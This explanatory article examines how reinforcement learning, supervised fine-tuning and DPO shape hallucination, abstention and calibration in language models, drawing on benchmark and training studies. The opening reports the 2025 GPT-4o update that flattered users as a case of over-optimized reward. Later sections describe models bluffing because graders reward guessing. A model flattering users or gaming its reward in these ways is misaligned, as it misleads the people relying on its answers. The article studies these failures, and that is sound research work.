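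In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes a chat in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model's reply described this as "incredibly powerful". The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own measures. Lambert treats the case as an example of over-optimization, in which a model's training score keeps improving while its real usefulness declines. Flattery and invented facts are different faults, but both can arise when training rewards answers that please whoever scores them.

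Developers can also use preference rewards to reduce hallucination. For GPT-4, OpenAI added comparisons between answers with and without hallucinations to the reward model's training data. It reports that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly more often, but its probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were correct.

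### Rewards for right answers only

When a program can check answers, a model can't raise its score by persuading a judge, but it can still do so by guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, the penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer is zero, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects refusals. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. In one original problem, the task is to find a suitable word count for a speech that lasts between half an hour and three-quarters of an hour at 150 words per minute. The problem can't be solved if either the speaking rate or the duration is missing.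 Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and judged 87% of them correct.

Shi and colleagues then trained four open models with RL on the original problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases, and most of the trained models hardly ever refused. They call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

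The paper's remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. A model earned 1 point for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after each of the two kinds of training. The last column gives the average change in accuracy over five sets of answerable mathematics problems, calculated from the paper's results.

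| Model | Training | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard RL | 1% | 1% | 1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With 10% unanswerable | 81% | 94% | 73% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Standard RL | 8% | 9% | 2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | With 10% unanswerable | 85% | 99% | 90% | −3.6 points |
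| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Standard RL | 0% | 1% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | With 10% unanswerable | 79% | 70% | 75% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Standard RL | 0% | 16% | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | With 10% unanswerable | 4% | 35% | 1% | −2.2 points |

A small change to the data restored refusals in the three larger models, with a modest loss of accuracy, but barely worked for the smallest. The effect also carried over from mathematics to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The eight test sets contain no answerable factual questions, and a program that refused everything would score 100% in the middle three columns, so these results don't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

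The remedy teaches a model mainly to recognize faulty questions, which is not the same as recognizing its own ignorance. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing pays only if

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If the model cannot tell sound problems from altered ones, $u$ is 10%, and it should refuse whenever its chance of solving the problem is below 11%. If it can tell that a problem is sound, $u$ is zero and it should always guess, however hard the problem is. A question about an obscure person's birthday is sound, so this reward gives the model no reason to refuse it.

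AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of test sets, covers a wider range of questions that a model should decline, including ones with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. It found that training models to reason step by step lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and a carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. These findings agree with the hallucination tax, but both mostly concern whether a question has an answer. TruthRL and the related methods in the previous section show that RL can also increase abstention on sound questions if it penalizes wrong answers.

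### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Even if developers widely adopt such rewards, a model trained on them may look worse in public comparisons. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist through later training. They call a grader binary if it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. This is the case $\lambda = 0$, in which abstaining is never a model's best response.

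Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. These include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which use multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch works. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

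Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini when only right answers count, but subtracting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead by 13.9 points to 12.9 per 100 questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but changing their scoring. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. The instruction would also include the scoring rule from the previous section, which deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer when the confidence threshold is $t$. Several exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT.

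Models A and B from the first section illustrate the effect. Both get 60 of 100 questions right, but A's confidence (90% on half of them, 30% on the rest) matches its accuracy, while B states 90% on all of them. If each model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds the threshold, their scores are:

| Threshold in the question | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
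| 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 75% | 3 | 30 | −60 |

The usual scoring, in the top row, cannot tell the two models apart. (The preprint prints a cost of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Earlier benchmarks that penalized wrong answers mostly left the penalty out of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want it stated because the right level of caution depends on it, and a hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to have that level of caution. If the instructions state how confident a model should be before answering, the same model can perform best at every confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at different thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

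If developers also train with the proposed penalties, they risk teaching the model to abstain from every question, as described in the previous section. The penalties also don't help when a grader accepts a bluff, which Kalai and colleagues concede can happen when language models do the grading. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since some errors are more serious than others.

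The causal claim is also less well supported than the mathematics. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train towards it or use its results to choose between versions. The preprint supports this link with its survey of grading rules, not with an experiment in which changing the benchmarks reduced hallucinations. Developers may have other reasons to prefer models that guess, such as users who dislike not getting an answer.

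### What the scores of deployed models can tell

Some newer benchmarks do penalize errors. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, asks 6,000 factual questions. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts abstentions as 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. At launch, only three of the tested models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Most scored below the zero they would have received for declining every question.

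HalluHard (2026) tests longer conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and requires models to cite sources for their claims. The best system in its published comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Companies have since replaced the models in both comparisons, so the figures describe the field in late 2025 and early 2026.

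Such scores depend on both how many questions a model can answer and how often it abstains on the rest. Suppose two models each guess wrongly on half of the questions they cannot answer and abstain on the other half. If one answers 40% of all questions correctly, it gets 30% wrong and scores 10 on the AA-Omniscience index. If the other answers 20% correctly, it gets 40% wrong and scores −20, even though it is just as likely to abstain when it cannot answer. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports wrong answers as a share of all questions that a model did not get right, which would be 50% for both.

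Even that figure cannot show which stage of training is responsible, because two deployed models usually differ in their pretraining text, SFT data, rewards and hidden instructions, and companies seldom publish these in detail. Imitation can also pass on the effects of RL. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, student models copied the overconfidence of teachers trained with RL.

People have already made mistakes by inferring a model's training method from its behavior. Many users blamed RLHF for the strange confidence of text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model that often settled on one very specific answer without good reason. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects this claim and apologizes for helping to spread it. OpenAI had trained the model with supervised learning on written examples and on model outputs that people rated highly, not with RLHF. The suspicion was reasonable, since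 RL does tend to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, but this model became overconfident without it.

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers have to train copies of one model from the same starting point, change only the training method or the reward, and test all the copies with the same prompts. In such comparisons, Shi and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable problems used in RL, and Damani and colleagues varied the reward. Both found that changing how RL was done could undo much of the damage to reliability.

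## Whether the gain comes from reinforcement learning or from the feedback it carries

Goldberg argues that reliable answers require RL, but he counts any method that uses an external scoring function as RL. Whether much of the evidence supports his claim depends on this definition. For example, R-Tuning uses the ordinary SFT loss, but its labels come from an answer key, which is an external scorer. If R-Tuning makes a model more reliable, that result supports Goldberg's claim under his definition but counts against it under the narrower definition of Jiang and colleagues.

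The case for reinforcement learning includes two claims. The first is that human text alone cannot teach a model the limits of its knowledge. Critics who write "I don't know" as the training answer to questions a model failed already accept this. The second is that the model must also learn from its own outputs during training, which needs separate evidence.

### Whose outputs, and whether anyone checks them

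It helps to sort training methods by who wrote the outputs and whether anyone checked that they were right.

| Who wrote the outputs | Nobody checks them | Someone checks them |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstrator | SFT on human answers; ordinary distillation | SFT on another model's answers, with the wrong ones removed |
| The model itself | On-policy distillation | Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers; RL with an answer key |

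Goldberg would count on-policy distillation as RL, since the teacher's probabilities are an external score, but nobody checks whether the answers are right. RLHF belongs in the bottom right cell only to the extent that the judges check facts. R-Tuning does not fit any cell, because it grades the model's own replies but trains mostly on the answer key.

Only methods that grade the model's own answers, such as R-Tuning, collect information about the model's errors. Checking a demonstrator's answers does not show whether the model would have answered correctly.

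### What a "no" adds

Before he encountered Schulman's argument, Goldberg preferred RL for a different reason. Demonstrations give only positive feedback, whereas in RL the model can try an answer and learn that it is wrong. A hostile or careless demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, but the learner is harder to mislead if it can propose its own guesses and the teacher replies truthfully.

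Suppose a learner has to work out which whole numbers from 1 to 100 belong to a set, and the demonstrator names 4, 8, 16 and 32. The set could be the powers of two, the multiples of four or the even numbers. Naming 1 would rule out the last two, because 1 is a power of two but is odd, but the demonstrator may never name it. A learner that can ask whether 12 belongs to the set, and is told that it doesn't, can rule out both with that one question.

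The argument is weaker when the demonstrator is not hostile. If the four numbers are random draws from the set, their pattern is evidence of which set they came from. There are 7 powers of two up to 100 and 25 multiples of four, so these four draws are about $(25/7)^4 \approx 163$ times as probable if the set is the powers of two. A learner that minimizes log loss will therefore favor the smaller set without ever being told "no".

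Goldberg accordingly gives this argument less weight than the one about knowledge, which holds even if the examples are a fair sample.

Some evidence suggests that negative feedback is powerful by itself. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or exceeded standard RL on reasoning tasks. The penalties shifted probability from wrong outputs to other plausible ones. If a model is penalized for giving a wrong birthday, some of the probability could shift to "I don't know", but some could also shift to the other 364 dates.

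### Fine-tuning on a model's own right answers

Several methods use judgments of the model's own outputs but keep the SFT loss. The simplest is filtering:

1. The model generates several answers to each question.
2. A checker discards the wrong ones.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest with the usual next-token loss.
4. The updated model generates new answers, and the process repeats.

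If the developer draws new answers after every update, the average step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) \right], \qquad r = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ is right, otherwise } 0$$

This is the simplest form of RL. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls it 1–0 Reinforce and notes that it amounts to SFT on the model's correct answers. So the computation is RL if the developer draws new answers at every step, but most people would call it SFT if the developer draws them once and saves them to a file.

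The filter acts as the reward and can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that on a group of hard questions a model is right 10% of the time, wrong 40% of the time and abstains otherwise. If the filter keeps only right answers, it removes every abstention, and the remaining texts don't show that only one attempt in ten was right. The model learns to answer such questions, as it would under RL with no penalty for errors. To preserve abstention, the developer needs a rule for when to keep it. Yang and colleagues' "Absolute" method used an apology whenever all ten answers were wrong.

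A developer can also keep every answer and put a label in front of it, "right" or "wrong". After training on these texts, the model receives the label "right" with each new question. If it has learned the data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of its answers:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right} \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(\text{right} \mid x)}$$

For the questions in the data, this is the same distribution that filtering produces, although the model has also learned what wrong answers look like.

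For unknown facts, this method has the same problem that Gao found in imitation. Every birthday answer labeled "right" contains a date, including the few lucky guesses. A model given this label outputs a date as if it had already guessed correctly, even when it has no idea which date is right. RL with a penalty for errors avoids this because it averages over lucky and unlucky guesses. R-Tuning avoids it by placing the label after the answer, so the model has to predict whether the answer is right instead of assuming that it is.

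### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Filtering either keeps an output or discards it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model does something similar by degrees. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and updates it to a posterior. In the formula for the best policy from the previous section, the starting model $\pi_0$ is the prior and the reward acts as the evidence. With a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the formula is

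$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this into the RL objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as moving the model as close as possible to the posterior $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the result was already known in control research.

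Suppose a model asked for an unknown birthday invents a date 60% of the time and abstains 40% of the time. A wrong date scores −1 and abstaining scores 0. If we ignore the rare lucky guess, invented dates still have a probability of 36% under the posterior with $\beta = 1$, but less than 0.01% with $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the score count as stronger evidence, until it is nearly conclusive.

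The formula also shows why the starting model matters so much. If $\pi_0$ never abstains, the posterior never abstains either, whatever the reward. If $\pi_0$ abstains 0.1% of the time, the posterior with $\beta = 0.1$ abstains 96% of the time, but RL may never reach that posterior because it so rarely samples an abstention to reward. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and choosing the right one but failing to reach it. The KARL models that never resumed abstaining in Gao and colleagues' work failed in the second way.

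Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. Among the harms they list is the loss of usable uncertainty estimates. They argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models because RL without the penalty ruins the model, and because Generative Distributional Control, which is not equivalent to RL, gets comparable results by minimizing a slightly different divergence. In their view, the reward and the starting model define a target. Ways to approach it include RL and discarding bad outputs each time the model is used.

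This account describes an ideal. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. The result of a Bayesian update also depends on the quality of its evidence. In the earlier example, training moved a model from 60% to 92% on an answer that was right 60% of the time. That is a Bayesian update too, but it treats the score as evidence about which output to produce, not about how likely the output is to be true.

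### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, a reader of Goldberg's essay asked whether one could train on preferences with a supervised loss and leave out the RL. That same month, Rafailov and colleagues published a method that does this, direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the posterior and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

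A reward model learns from the difference between the scores of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the model being trained and its starting point:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

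DPO needs no separate reward model, only a file of answer pairs in which someone has marked the better one. For Goldberg this is RL because somebody scored the answers, but for Jiang and colleagues it is not, because the model does not learn from answers it generates during training.

DPO gives the model negative feedback, but only on the answers in its dataset, which the model might never have written. It also reproduces the judges' mistakes, because it has the same objective as RLHF. If the judges prefer invented birthdays to "I don't know", both methods favor invented birthdays.

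### Why sampling can help when the data are the same

If DPO and RLHF have the same target, RLHF's extra steps should be unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two have the same best solution if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scoring functions and training finds the optimum. They also argue from information theory that sampling from the model cannot create new human judgments, because the reward model learns from the same human comparisons that DPO uses.

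Their experiments contradict this theory. They trained Pythia models to summarize texts in an offline and an online condition, using the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss in both. In the offline condition, the model trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online condition, the researchers first trained a reward model on these comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The online models had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as judge, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers varied the amount of data.

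Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by the relative difficulty of judging and writing. A simple function may be enough to recognize a good summary, and a simple function takes fewer examples to learn. RL then searches only for policies that do well by this simple standard, whereas offline training searches among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

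- With summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
- With a score that counts how many words match a particular human-written summary, online training gave no improvement. A judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could simply write it out.

Recalling a birthday resembles the word-matching test, because a reward model needs the same stored fact to recognize the right date as the language model needs to produce it. On this explanation, RL with a learned reward model should have little advantage for obscure facts. It might still help with abstention, because recognizing that a name is unfamiliar is simpler than recalling the person's birthday.

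The information argument does not apply to RL with an answer key. Each time TruthRL compares a new answer with the reference, the result shows whether the current model gets that question right, which no set of demonstrations contains. Swamy and colleagues measured which summaries a judge preferred, so their results concern quality and not whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning only memorizes

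The best-known comparison of SFT and RL is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It used a card game, in which a model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24, and a navigation task based on real streets. Each task had a text version and an image version. The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, with the same amount of computation for each.

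They then changed the rules for the test. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rules. The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct single steps.

| Test with new rules | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
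|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The harm from SFT was much larger than the gain from RL. RL also needed SFT first, since every run that started from the base model without SFT failed. But RL could not repair a model that had already had too much SFT.

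Part of RL's gain came from feedback more detailed than a score. A checking program returned a written explanation of what was wrong with the model's formula, and the model could try again. RL raised the model's score on the card game with new rules by about half a point when the model had one attempt, and by 6 points when it had ten attempts and the same amount of computation.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the failure of SFT comes from the data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5 7B solved none of the puzzles when the prompt asked for numbers instead. When the researchers kept that prompt but accepted the old words, it solved 93%. The model could still play the game, but it had learned to ignore the part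 of the prompt that never changed in training.

The researchers therefore varied the names of the moves and the values of the cards in the training prompts. In some versions they also added written-out reasoning to the answers. These are the success rates for Qwen:

| Training | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
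| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT on reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

The best version of SFT beat RL in all four tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, RL did better on five cards, 37% to 23%.

However, the reasoning came from a model, not from people. Lin, Sang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each task with RL, sampled 16 answers to every question and discarded the wrong ones. Their best SFT data therefore depend on both RL and a further round of checking. The comparison shows that training on a set of texts can give another model the benefits of feedback, but it does not show that feedback is unnecessary. The gain from 0% to 89% with varied prompts is better evidence for imitation, because those answers came from a search program, without any RL.

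Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier researchers often stopped SFT too soon. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the right final answer. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B followed instructions worse than before training. After eight passes, it followed them better than before training, and its score on a programming test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Training on lower-quality solutions instead reduced the programming score to 20.4%.

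Unlike the studies of card games and puzzles, this one includes a test related to hallucination, HaluEval. The score rose from 54.7% to 72.8% with the checked solutions and to 62.7% with the lower-quality ones. A separate run with only one pass but the same number of update steps scored higher on HaluEval, at 75.2%, but was worse at mathematics. Ren and colleagues also found that the training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They compared only sets of SFT data, so their results cannot show whether RL would have done better on HaluEval.

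*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise filters the SFT data to try to narrow the gap for models that process images.

Others have changed the loss instead of the data. An SFT step on the demonstrator's answer $y^*$ can be written as an RL step:

$$\nabla \ln \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) \right]$$

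The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero unless the model's answer exactly matches the demonstrator's, and it is larger the less probable that answer was. A matching answer with a probability of 50% gets a reward of 2, and one with a probability of 2%, such as "Solo" when the model is choosing among 50 film titles, gets 50. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute SFT's poor generalization to this hidden reward. They multiply each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels the division, and report better results than standard SFT in mathematics, programming and tasks with images.

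This method uses no scorer and no outputs from the model, so its gains come from neither RL nor feedback. It also reduces the weight of answers to which the model assigns low probability, which often include facts the model has not learned. It might therefore teach the model to guess less, but better mathematics scores do not measure that effect.

### Why training on its own outputs helps a model retain what it knows

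Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much SFT and RL make a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. Models trained with RL learned the new task and kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while SFT models that did equally well on the new task lost much more.

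RL differs from SFT in using the model's own outputs and in using wrong answers as negative examples. To separate the two, the researchers tested four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Who wrote the outputs | Wrong answers used as negative examples | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model | No | Little |
| SimPO (similar to DPO) | Others | Yes | Much |
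| SFT | Others | No | Much |

Here negative examples made little difference, and training on the model's own outputs prevented most of the forgetting. This contradicts a study from the same year by Lai and colleagues, who also found that RL causes less forgetting but attributed this to negative examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to how far training moves the model's probabilities on the new task. Suppose a model gives three correct wordings of an answer with probabilities of 40%, 8% and 2%, and is otherwise wrong. If we keep only the right answers, their shares become 80%, 16% and 4%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A demonstrator who always uses the third wording would move the model by $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$, although the answers are no more correct. In the researchers'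 experiments, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition model and 71% in the language models. (They measured it in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, which predicted slightly better.)

If the distance determines how much a model forgets, SFT should match RL when its data stay close to the model's own outputs. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did give the same trade-off as RL. In the image-recognition model, where the researchers could calculate the closest set of correct labels, SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. These results also fit Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a penalty on changes in output probabilities protects known facts during SFT.

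The benefit to reliability is indirect. A model that retains more facts gives fewer wrong answers, but staying close to the starting model also preserves that model's tendencies, including any overconfidence. Shenfeld and colleagues measured task performance, not calibration or abstention.

### How much a few demonstrations can teach

Another argument for imitation is that a model needs very few examples. LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model's alignment performance, meaning how well it responds to instructions, was comparable to that of much larger models. Chu and colleagues cite LIMA as evidence that SFT teaches a format in which the model can use abilities it already has.

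That agrees with Schulman's view that imitation can teach a model how to admit ignorance but not when. Kapoor and colleagues also got most of the benefit of their training from about 1,000 examples, but theirs were the model's own graded answers. Each example therefore recorded whether the model had answered correctly, which a well-written demonstration does not.

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL study comes closer to directly comparing RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on abstention. TruthRL did far better than SFT that used the model's own reasoning as training data. Both methods drew on the model's outputs and an answer key, so feedback alone does not explain the difference. But TruthRL also penalized wrong answers and kept grading new answers as the model changed. To find out which of these mattered, researchers could give both methods the same number of graded answers and the same scoring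 rule, and grade new answers from the model between rounds of SFT.
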